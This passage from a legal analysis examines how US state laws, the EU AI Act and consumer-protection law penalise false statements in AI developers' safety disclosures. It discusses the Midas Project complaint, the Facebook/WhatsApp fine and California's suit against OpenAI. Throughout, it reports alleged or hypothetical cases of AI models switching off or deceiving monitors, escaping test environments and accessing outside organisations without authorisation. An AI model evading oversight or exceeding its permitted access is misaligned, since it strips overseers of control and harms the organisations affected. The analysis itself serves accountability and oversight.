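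The Midas Project based its case on the wording of the framework, which it read as requiring special safeguards against misalignment for a model with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, and OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

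OpenAI said this reading was wrong, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability and so didn't need the safeguards. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

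OpenAI said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, which are indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and was still developing better methods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

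Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's explanation. He wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him from reading the relevant documents. Encode had supported SB 53 too, so neither critic was neutral about the law's first test.

There was no official finding when Nolan reported the dispute. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

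The allegation raises two separate legal questions. The first is whether OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly and OpenAI skipped a required safeguard, that would be a violation even if OpenAI had honestly misunderstood its own document. The second is whether OpenAI made a false statement when it claimed to have complied. The framework's ambiguity helps OpenAI a good deal on this second question, because a company can reasonably state that it followed a rule if the rule supports its reading. Calvin's objection challenges this defence, since a reading that the text does not support would not be reasonable.

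A system card can explain what a framework already means, but a developer should not use it to change the framework without announcing the change. If "in conjunction with" added a new condition, OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days. The explanation in the safety report would not have met that duty by itself.

OpenAI's statement that the model "did not demonstrate" autonomy in proxy evaluations is a claim about test results, and it could be true even if the model could work independently for long periods. "The model lacks long-range autonomy" would have been a stronger claim based on the same evidence. If OpenAI gave Cal OES an assessment of its own use of the model, an account of the same tests and doubts would support the company's good faith, but a description of staff leaving the model to work alone for days would make its public position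 much harder to defend. Outsiders cannot see the filings to check.

### How New York and Illinois differ

According to the National Law Review, New York's original RAISE Act prohibited omissions and false or materially misleading statements only if developers made them "knowingly". The legislature then replaced this clause with California's wording in the amended text from the New York State Senate.

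Under the replacement clause, the state no longer has to prove that the developer knew the statement was false, although the developer can now plead good faith and reasonableness. The original clause covered only documents produced under the Act. The replacement has no such limit, so it can apply to an interview or a blog post. But the replacement helps developers by dropping the express reference to omissions. Under the original wording, the state could have argued that knowingly leaving the monitoring episode out of a transparency report broke the false-statement rule by itself. Now it must show that the omission made something else misleading, or that the report lacked a required item.

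The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The old maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois adopted the same ban and exception in section 10(f) of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law includes both and that its penalties match New York's.

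| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Mental state | No intent required; exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable | Same | Same |
| Omissions | Covered only if they make a statement misleading | Same; the original Act named omissions | Same |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |
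| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Private suit | None for the penalty | Act creates none | Act creates none |

New York's Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. This limit is unlikely to exclude a major developer with customers there. Neither New York nor Illinois specifies that a "subsequent" violation must be of the same kind as the first. A developer that paid a penalty for a late incident report in 2027 might therefore face the $3 million maximum if it made its first false statement in 2028.

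The penalties under the three laws also add up, because each law preserves duties and remedies under other law. From January 2027, a single false sentence in a system card could cost a developer up to $3 million across the three states, or $7 million if New York and Illinois treated it as a subsequent violation. The developer would presumably argue that three penalties for one sentence are excessive, and courts may well take account of what it has already paid.

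Both states have a separate rule for the disclosure statement about a large frontier developer's owners and contacts. The rule covers any "false information", with no materiality requirement or good-faith exception. In Illinois, the state agency can charge the developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the information. These disclosure statements will rarely conflict with a system card.

Illinois's ban on false statements starts in January 2027, a year before the state requires large developers to have a framework, according to the National Law Review. During 2027 a developer could still break the ban by making false claims about its framework. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a company that has published one for California already has such a document. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier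 AI* notes that the audit requirement does not apply until 2028, so no independent auditor will be checking the company's claims under Illinois law in the first year.

### Whether the bans encourage silence

Critics of California's ban argue that it gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Under subdivision (e), a developer that publishes a frank essay about how its models might escape control takes on some legal risk with every sentence, which it could avoid by publishing nothing. Companies might be most reluctant to make uncertain or unpopular claims, which may be the ones the public most needs to hear, because it is hard to predict what a court would later consider reasonable.

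The usual reply is that large developers cannot stay silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish some accounts of catastrophic risk and file others. The penalty for a missing document can be as large as the penalty for a false statement. The ban on false statements makes these duties more effective, since they would achieve little if companies could meet them with falsehoods. The good-faith exception also protects a company that makes an honest mistake despite taking care.

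This reply is convincing for the main results when a model is released. A large developer cannot avoid the ban by leaving a catastrophic-risk assessment out of its transparency report, because that would break another part of the Act. The reply is weaker for the details of those results, because the Act requires summaries but sets no standards for them. A cautious lawyer can cut a frank page to three safe sentences and still argue that the report complies.

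The Act's duties do not remove the incentive to stay silent when speech is voluntary. No provision compels an executive to discuss loss of control in an interview, or a research team to write about an alarming but preliminary result. Smaller frontier developers need not publish risk assessments either, although they have less to fear because the penalty does not apply to them.

Companies already had commercial reasons to avoid describing how their products might kill people, and a possible $1 million penalty adds little to those reasons for a firm with billions in revenue. The exception also makes careful speech fairly safe. A researcher who writes "we saw this twice and do not yet know why" has said little that could turn out to be false. The ban probably discourages confident reassurance more than honest warnings, since reassurance is easier to disprove and more tempting to exaggerate.

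The public may still learn less if lawyers trim the system card and the developer gives only Cal OES a fuller account. The ban seems to cover both documents, so a developer has some reason to be brief in each, but the system card has many more hostile readers. A larger share of the discrepancies might then be omissions and differences in detail rather than outright contradictions.

### The threat of federal preemption

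SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity. The contract exception should seldom excuse a false statement, because a developer bound by contract to keep information about a model secret can usually comply by saying nothing.

In early December 2026 the three state laws still stood, because Congress had not passed a statute to displace them. The Trump administration had spent a year trying to limit state regulation by other means. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department did so in January, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, but by May the Commerce Department's review of which state laws to target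 had stalled.

In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's objection that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Neither the executive order nor a policy statement can repeal SB 53. The administration would need a court to accept its arguments or Congress to pass a law.

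The White House asked for such a law in March. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the proposal would bar states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws to prevent fraud and protect consumers. A court could reasonably put the false-statement bans in either category. They resemble fraud law because they punish deception, but they apply only to developers and belong to statutes about managing the risks of development.

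Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the work in Congress. Their discussion draft of June 2026 would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have faced federal duties much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and outside audits every six months. For these developers, the draft might have replaced SB 53 with a stricter federal version.

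Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Generally applicable state law would still apply. It is unclear whether the bill would block the false-statement bans. A ban on misleading claims about risk might count as a transparency obligation, but a court might find that a duty not to mislead adds nothing substantive to what general law already requires. The court would also have to decide whether "new" excludes laws that states passed before the federal Act.

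Federal preemption could remove both the state rules against inconsistent claims and the evidence of them. If Congress displaced the states' reporting duties but left general consumer law in place, a state could still sue over a deceptive system card. But developers would no longer have to send Cal OES the quarterly summaries that might show what they knew. The state's ability to prove its case would then depend largely on whether the federal law required a comparable filing and let states see it.

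The politics have since moved in the states' favour. On 19 November Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", which would keep in force state laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal Act. Democrats had won both chambers in that month's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both are short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so any bill would probably still need President Trump's agreement.

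Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that the dispute continued at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticised a three-year preemption provision in the proposed federal legislation, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads one of the trade groups that had sought changes to SB 53, argued for a single national standard. Until Congress settles the question, a developer that publishes a system card in January 2027 has to be ready to defend it under all three states' bans on false statements.

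## EU fines for incorrect or misleading information

The EU's AI Act penalises developers for giving false or incomplete information to the authorities. The rule does not cover what a developer tells the public, and the EU has no equivalent of the three American states' bans on false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum fine under the Act is far higher than in any of those states.

Article 101(1)(b) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission's *Article 101* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

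### From request to fine

The process normally starts with a formal request under Article 91, which lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents and other information it needs to check whether a provider is meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

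Suppose the AI Office asks a developer to list every occasion in the first half of the year when one of its models interfered with monitoring. The model did so three times, each time by switching the monitoring tool off. The developer could break the rule with any of these answers:

- "None", which is incorrect;
- a list of two of the episodes, which is incomplete;
- "Our monitoring tool recorded no interference", which is true but misleading, because the tool was off.

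The EU rule is stricter than the state bans in one respect, because it covers "incomplete" information. A developer can be fined for a pure omission if the AI Office's question covered the missing fact. If the office asks only about models on the EU market, a developer can leave out an episode involving a purely internal model and still give a complete answer.

The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A developer would have a good defence if it searched its logs properly and still missed an episode, but not if it answered without checking them. In California, by contrast, the developer would probably have to prove that it acted in good faith.

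The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover (revenue) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, the rule refers to the turnover of the whole corporate group, which would raise the maximum considerably for a developer that belongs to a larger technology company.

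Article 101 has no materiality requirement, so even a small mistake could in theory be an infringement. But the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. Before deciding, it must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

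It is unclear whether the rule covers information that the Commission did not request, such as an incident report or a Model Report under the Code of Practice. The rule mentions Article 91 only in the words about failing to comply, not in those about incorrect information. Article 99(5), a similar rule for other authorities, covers information supplied "in reply to a request", which suggests that the drafters would have put the same limit in Article 101 if they had wanted it. But the Commission's own summary of Article 101, which is not legally binding, mentions only "requested information or documents". A developer that files without a request has also had no warning about fines. The AI Office can avoid the problem by formally asking the developer to confirm what it has already filed.

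Article 99(5) sets a lower maximum fine of 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. According to Freshfields, it applies to information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain high-risk AI systems. The developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum of €200 million. This provision will seldom apply to the models that system cards describe, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. Mondaq notes that the AI Office also oversees AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. The provision might still apply if a national authority asked for a model's technical documentation and the developer gave it a false version.

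### Why a misleading system card does not breach the rule

If the developer tells the AI Office the truth about the disabled monitoring tool but claims in its April system card that the model never interfered with monitoring, it has not broken Article 101(1)(b), because the Commission received accurate information. The rule does not protect customers, even if the card misleads many of them.

If the developer instead publishes a frank card and denies the episode to the AI Office, it risks a fine, and the card would help prove the infringement. Article 101(1)(b) gives a developer a strong reason to be accurate with the regulator but almost none with the public. California's ban, by contrast, seems to cover both false statements.

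The rule covers a system card if the developer uses it to answer the Commission. A developer asked about its monitoring tests might attach the card, and any half-truth in it would then be misleading information supplied to the Commission.

The AI Office could also ask the developer whether a particular claim in the card is accurate and complete. If the developer falsely answered "yes", it would risk a fine. If it answered "no", it would be admitting in writing that its public claim was wrong or incomplete, and would struggle to justify leaving the card uncorrected. The AI Office can therefore press a developer to correct a public statement even where it cannot fine the developer for making it.

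### Facebook and WhatsApp

The Commission had not fined an AI developer under Article 101 by early December 2026. The closest example comes from merger law. In 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about the takeover of WhatsApp.

Facebook notified the Commission of its planned takeover of WhatsApp in August 2014. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could automatically match its users' accounts with their WhatsApp accounts. It was considering whether combined accounts would shield the merged company from competition (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). Facebook stated in the notification form that it would be unable to match the accounts reliably and automatically. It repeated this on 23 September in reply to a request the Commission had sent five days earlier (European Commission, *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers*, 2017). The Commission approved the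 takeover on 3 October.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. SCL's *Facebook, WhatsApp and Competition Investigation* reports that the stated aims included better friend suggestions and more relevant advertisements on Facebook. The announcement visibly conflicted with the 2014 answers, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) contrasts the two.

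The European Commission's investigation began before the announcement. The *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, written by the official who checked that the procedure was fair, shows that Facebook sent the Commission a paper about planned product improvements on 30 June 2016. The improvements relied on a form of user matching that, Facebook wrote, "was not widely available in 2014". On 28 July the Commission formally demanded information and explained its concern that Facebook's 2014 answers might have been incorrect or misleading. Facebook replied on 3 August and supplied internal documents over the following days, so the Commission was already comparing its old and new accounts when the public learned of the change.

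The Commission found that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. Facebook's phrase "not widely available in 2014" suggests instead that the technology had improved since the merger.

In December 2016 the Commission sent Facebook its formal objections, and in March 2017 Facebook acknowledged that it had given incorrect or misleading information and had been negligent. It also gave up its rights to a hearing and to see the Commission's file. The Commission imposed the fine on 18 May for two infringements, one in the notification form and one in the later reply.

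The Commission concluded that Facebook had been "at least negligent". Facebook's staff knew that matching was possible, and the company knew that the point was relevant and that it had to give correct information. This finding allowed the Commission to fine Facebook without deciding whether it had lied. A Facebook spokesman quoted by TechCentral said the errors "were not intentional", which is compatible with the finding of negligence.

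The Merger Regulation allowed a maximum fine of 1% of turnover, which Agence Europe puts at about twice what Facebook was actually fined. Facebook's cooperation helped reduce the fine.

The false answers did not affect the approval of the takeover. In 2014 the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and concluded that the deal would still not harm competition. The Commission can withdraw an approval based on false information, as Mondaq notes, but it left this one in place. It still treated the infringements as serious because they had prevented it from having all the relevant information. The European Consumer Organisation welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered the merger.

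### What carries over to AI filings

The Facebook decision was made under merger law, which has its own penalty rule, so it does not bind the Commission in a case under the AI Act. But both laws punish a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect or misleading information, and the Commission would probably reason similarly.

| | Merger Regulation | AI Act, Article 101(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
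| Who must be accurate | Companies in a merger review | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Fault | Intent or negligence | Intent or negligence |
| Maximum fine | 1% of turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| False information without effect on the regulator's decision | Still an infringement | Untested; the text does not require an effect |
| False public statement beside an accurate filing | Not covered | Not covered |

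The Commission relied on what Facebook's staff knew in general, and did not specify in its press release whether the people who knew about matching helped write the answers. An AI developer should therefore not expect to escape a fine by showing that the lawyers who wrote its filing did not know about the disabled monitoring tool. If its engineers knew, the company can be negligent for failing to ask them.

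Facebook made essentially the same false claim in two documents, and the Commission counted each as a separate infringement. A developer that copies an error from one answer to the next might likewise commit a new infringement each time. The developer also could not defend itself by arguing that the AI Office would have taken no action had it known the truth.

The comparison is weaker for questions about what a model can do. Facebook's staff knew that account matching was possible, whereas an AI developer may not know whether its model can evade monitoring. If a later test shows that it can, an earlier denial was incorrect but not necessarily negligent. As with public statements, a developer is safer reporting what its tests found than claiming that the model cannot do something.

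In the Facebook case, the confidential answers were false, and a later public announcement conflicted with them. The decision is therefore of little use against a developer that is honest with the regulator but misleads the public. The Commission stressed that its decision was unrelated to any consumer-protection issues that WhatsApp's new terms might raise.

### Other EU rules on public statements

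Point (a) of Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a provider for infringing the Act's substantive duties, but few of these concern public statements. A false public summary of training content could lead to a fine of up to the same 3%, but such summaries have little bearing on a system card's claims about safety.

The duty to inform business customers is more promising. Providers must tell companies that build a model into their own products what it can do and where its limits lie, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes. A developer that uses its system card for this purpose and hides a serious weakness in monitoring may fail to give those companies the information they need. But the misleading card would not put the developer in breach of this duty if it had sent them a separate, accurate document.

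Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. If a developer relies on its business customers' monitoring as one of its safeguards, but misleads them about how easily the model can switch off a monitor, that safeguard might be inadequate. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed to reduce the risk, and the system card would be only part of the evidence. This would be much harder to prove than a false answer to a direct question.

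Signing the Code of Practice does not turn its commitments into law. Arab48 notes that the Code neither replaces the Act nor exempts a company from it. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it meets the same legal duties.

Where the Code requires a signatory to publish a summarised Model Report, a text that contradicts the full report would hardly count as that summary. The AI Office could decide that the signatory had not followed the Code, which would weaken the signatory's claim that it complies with the Act. To fine the signatory under point (a), the Commission would still have to show an infringement of the Act itself. The signatory might also argue that it published its system card voluntarily and not as the summary required by the Code.

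Article 101 requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets the size of a fine, but does not specify how. A company that kept its commitments can reasonably ask for a lower fine, though one that published a misleading summary would have trouble making that argument.

Consumer law covers public statements more directly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from misleading consumers in connection with the promotion, sale or supply of a product. It covers false statements and accurate ones presented in a way that deceives the average consumer. A trader may also break it by omitting important information that consumers need.

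Under the Directive, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct after advertising that it follows the code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision about the product. If a developer promotes its chatbot as compliant with the Code of Practice, the rule might apply when the developer breaks a commitment in that Code. The commitment to publish summaries fits the rule poorly because a company can dispute whether publication was necessary.

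Several limits make the Directive an awkward tool against a system card:

- It protects consumers, so it does not help a bank, a hospital or a researcher who relied on the card.
- The statement must be connected with selling or supplying a product. A company could argue that a technical report on catastrophic risk is not marketing, although that is harder if its advertisements repeat the report's claims.
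- The statement must be likely to change a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy or keep a subscription. Many consumers would not cancel a writing assistant because an earlier version had switched off a tool inside the company.
- National authorities and courts enforce it, and they do not automatically see what a developer told the AI Office.

The possible fines vary by country. When national authorities pursue a widespread infringement together, the maximum must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

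WhatsApp's 2016 update shows how consumer law and the duty to inform a regulator can apply separately to one set of events. On 11 May 2017, a week before the Commission fined Facebook, the Italian Competition Authority fined WhatsApp €3 million for breaking Italian consumer law. Mondaq reports that, in the authority's view, WhatsApp had in effect forced users to accept the new terms and share their data with Facebook. According to York University, the authority found that WhatsApp had misled users about whether they could keep using the service without agreeing. The Italian case concerned what WhatsApp told its users in 2016, while the Commission's case concerned what Facebook had told the Commission in 2014, and neither authority had to prove that the two accounts conflicted.

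### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply. Providers have longer to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began, so a reviewer has to check a model's release date before deciding whether its provider has broken the rules.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August. The AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release in one set of requests, and sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published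 detailed summaries of their training content.

Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may give a false sense of safety. According to Mondaq, for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers and misleads the AI Office. For models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, simple or not.

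dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's AI agent incidents, which included the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office acted because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. That criticism does not imply that any of the disclosures were false.

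The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires. But she said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe and which models had caused them.

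Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A company may therefore report every incident it has found and still give the Commission an incomplete account. Whether it was negligent would depend on how carefully it had looked. After a summer of such incidents, a developer would struggle to justify answering without a thorough search of its logs.

The question about numbers could also reveal whether a company gives regulators inconsistent figures. If OpenAI gave the Commission a much lower figure than the 80-plus losses of control it allegedly reported to California's Attorney General, the difference would need an explanation. It might be harmless, for example if one figure counted every loss of control and the other only incidents that affected European organisations.

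According to a further report on the November questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. A developer's reply about monitoring would be easy to compare with the monitoring chapter of its system card. If the developer told the Commission that monitoring was becoming unreliable but told customers that it worked well, the reply would not breach Article 101(1)(b), but the Commission would have good reason to ask about the card.

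Uuk also describes an open letter from three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without independent checks, the threat of a fine is weak because the Commission must first discover that an answer is false.

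OpenAI and Anthropic may also dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

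This dispute could also affect fines for false answers. If the Act did not cover a model in testing, its developer could argue that the Commission had no power to ask about it. The Commission could reply that Article 101(1)(b) punishes misleading information separately from any other infringement. The Facebook case supports that reply, since the company was fined even though its merger remained lawful, but it does not settle the point because the Commission's power to review the merger was not in doubt. A developer that doubts the Commission's authority would be wiser to object openly than to give a partial answer.

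In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. If the Commission opens proceedings, it could examine the accuracy of those replies as well as the incidents.

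## Consumer-protection suits and California's case against OpenAI

In the United States, as in Europe, general consumer-protection law covers what companies of every kind tell the public, so a state can sue over a misleading system card without relying on an AI statute. California Attorney General Rob Bonta is now applying existing state law to OpenAI. In his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he points to two legal advisories from 2025 in which he told businesses that develop, sell or use AI to comply with that law.

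### What the general laws require

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits three kinds of business practice:

- An unlawful practice is one that breaks another law. The UCL borrows that law, so a company that breaks almost any statute in the course of business may also be liable under the UCL.
- An unfair practice need not break any other law. Courts have used several tests, and a common one weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness.
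- A fraudulent practice is one that is likely to deceive members of the public. The name is confusing, because the state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer claims in its April system card that monitoring ran throughout its tests, although its model had switched the monitoring tool off in March. To prove a fraudulent practice, California would have to show that the claim was likely to deceive the card's readers, but not that any particular customer had read it. A private plaintiff would have a harder case, because they must have lost money or property through the practice, and a subscriber would usually also have to show that they relied on the claim.

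The main federal rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in or affecting commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertised a 98% detection rate without testing its monitor could therefore break Section 5 even if the figure later proved correct.

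Every state also has a law against deceptive practices. Many resemble Section 5 but differ in their details. Florida's law, for example, allows a penalty only if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

| | California's UCL, fraudulent practices | Section 5, deceptive practices | Florida's deceptive-practices act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | The public, or the group the company addressed | Reasonable consumers, or the group addressed | Reasonable consumers |
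| Reliance | Not needed in a state suit | Not needed | Not needed in a state suit |
| Intent | Not needed, but wilfulness can raise the penalty | Not needed | Not needed for a court order; a penalty requires actual or expected knowledge |
| Commercial context | A business practice | In or affecting commerce | In trade or commerce |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | Usually none for a first violation; penalties for breaking a later FTC order | $10,000 per violation |

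None of these laws has an exception like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that makes an honest mistake about its monitoring may therefore have a defence under SB 53 but still be liable under the UCL.

These laws cover half-truths but vary more in how they treat pure omissions. Under the UCL, a company is generally liable for silence only if it had a duty to disclose the fact or had said something that the fact contradicts. Illinois's consumer-fraud law expressly prohibits concealing a material fact if the company intends others to rely on the concealment. A developer that left the monitoring episode out of its card to reassure customers would therefore be more likely to be liable in Illinois, although the state would have to prove that intent.

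A developer might argue that a technical safety document is not commercial speech, so constitutional free-speech protection shields it from consumer law. Nike made a similar argument when an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it under the UCL. Kasky challenged press releases and letters to newspapers and universities in which Nike had responded to criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that these statements could count as commercial speech, partly because Nike was describing its own operations to an audience that included customers. The parties later settled.

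The free-speech argument would probably fail in California, because an AI developer that explains how it tests its models is describing its own operations, and business customers read system cards when they choose a model. The argument would be stronger for a research paper about a general problem in AI safety, even if the developer's own staff wrote it.

### Vague praise and checkable claims

Courts distinguish factual claims from "puffery", which is vague or subjective praise. Companies are not liable for puffery because a reasonable customer would not rely on it. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" is at least close to puffery, since there is no agreed way to rank models by alignment. A statement such as "The monitoring tool stayed on in every test" is a factual claim, because the developer's logs could prove it false.

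Many safety claims are harder to classify. "Robust monitoring" might be mere praise in an advertisement, but next to a table of detection rates in a system card, it suggests that the developer has measured how well the monitoring works. "Constant oversight" is easier to disprove, because a single substantial gap would contradict it.

The FTC's case against Uber concerned a similar claim. After reports in 2014 that its employees had misused riders' data, Uber told the public that it closely monitored their access. In 2017 the FTC alleged that Uber had built an automated monitoring system, stopped using it in less than a year, and then rarely monitored access for more than nine months. "Closely monitored" is imprecise, but customers could reasonably infer from it that Uber checked regularly. Uber settled without paying a fine. The FTC imposed stricter terms in 2018, after learning that Uber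 had hidden a second data breach from the agency during the investigation.

### What California alleges

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), partly through misleading statements to consumers and the public. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

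The California Attorney General contrasts what OpenAI told the public with what he says happened inside the company. The table groups his main allegations by subject and includes passages that the Associated Press quotes or summarises from the complaint. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

| Subject | What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What California alleges happened |
|---|---|---|
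| Oversight of tests | It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources |
| Monitoring | It monitored its models robustly | Its models tried to deceive monitors; it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
| Containment | It tested models in environments secure enough to prevent a break-out | Agents broke out, and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
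| Safeguards | It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed safeguards during experiments and training, and failed to follow its own internal policies |

Bonta will need the exact wording and date of each assurance. If OpenAI promised constant oversight in May and nobody was watching the agents in June, the promise was misleading whether or not managers knew. Their knowledge would still matter to the penalty, because a court must consider how wilful a UCL violation was. An internal warning from before the promise would be much more damaging than one from after it.

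To learn whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a developer may have to switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. It can still truthfully say that it tests its models safely if it keeps the test environment secure. Bonta's stronger allegation is that OpenAI removed these safeguards while it had evidence that the remaining ones could not contain its models.

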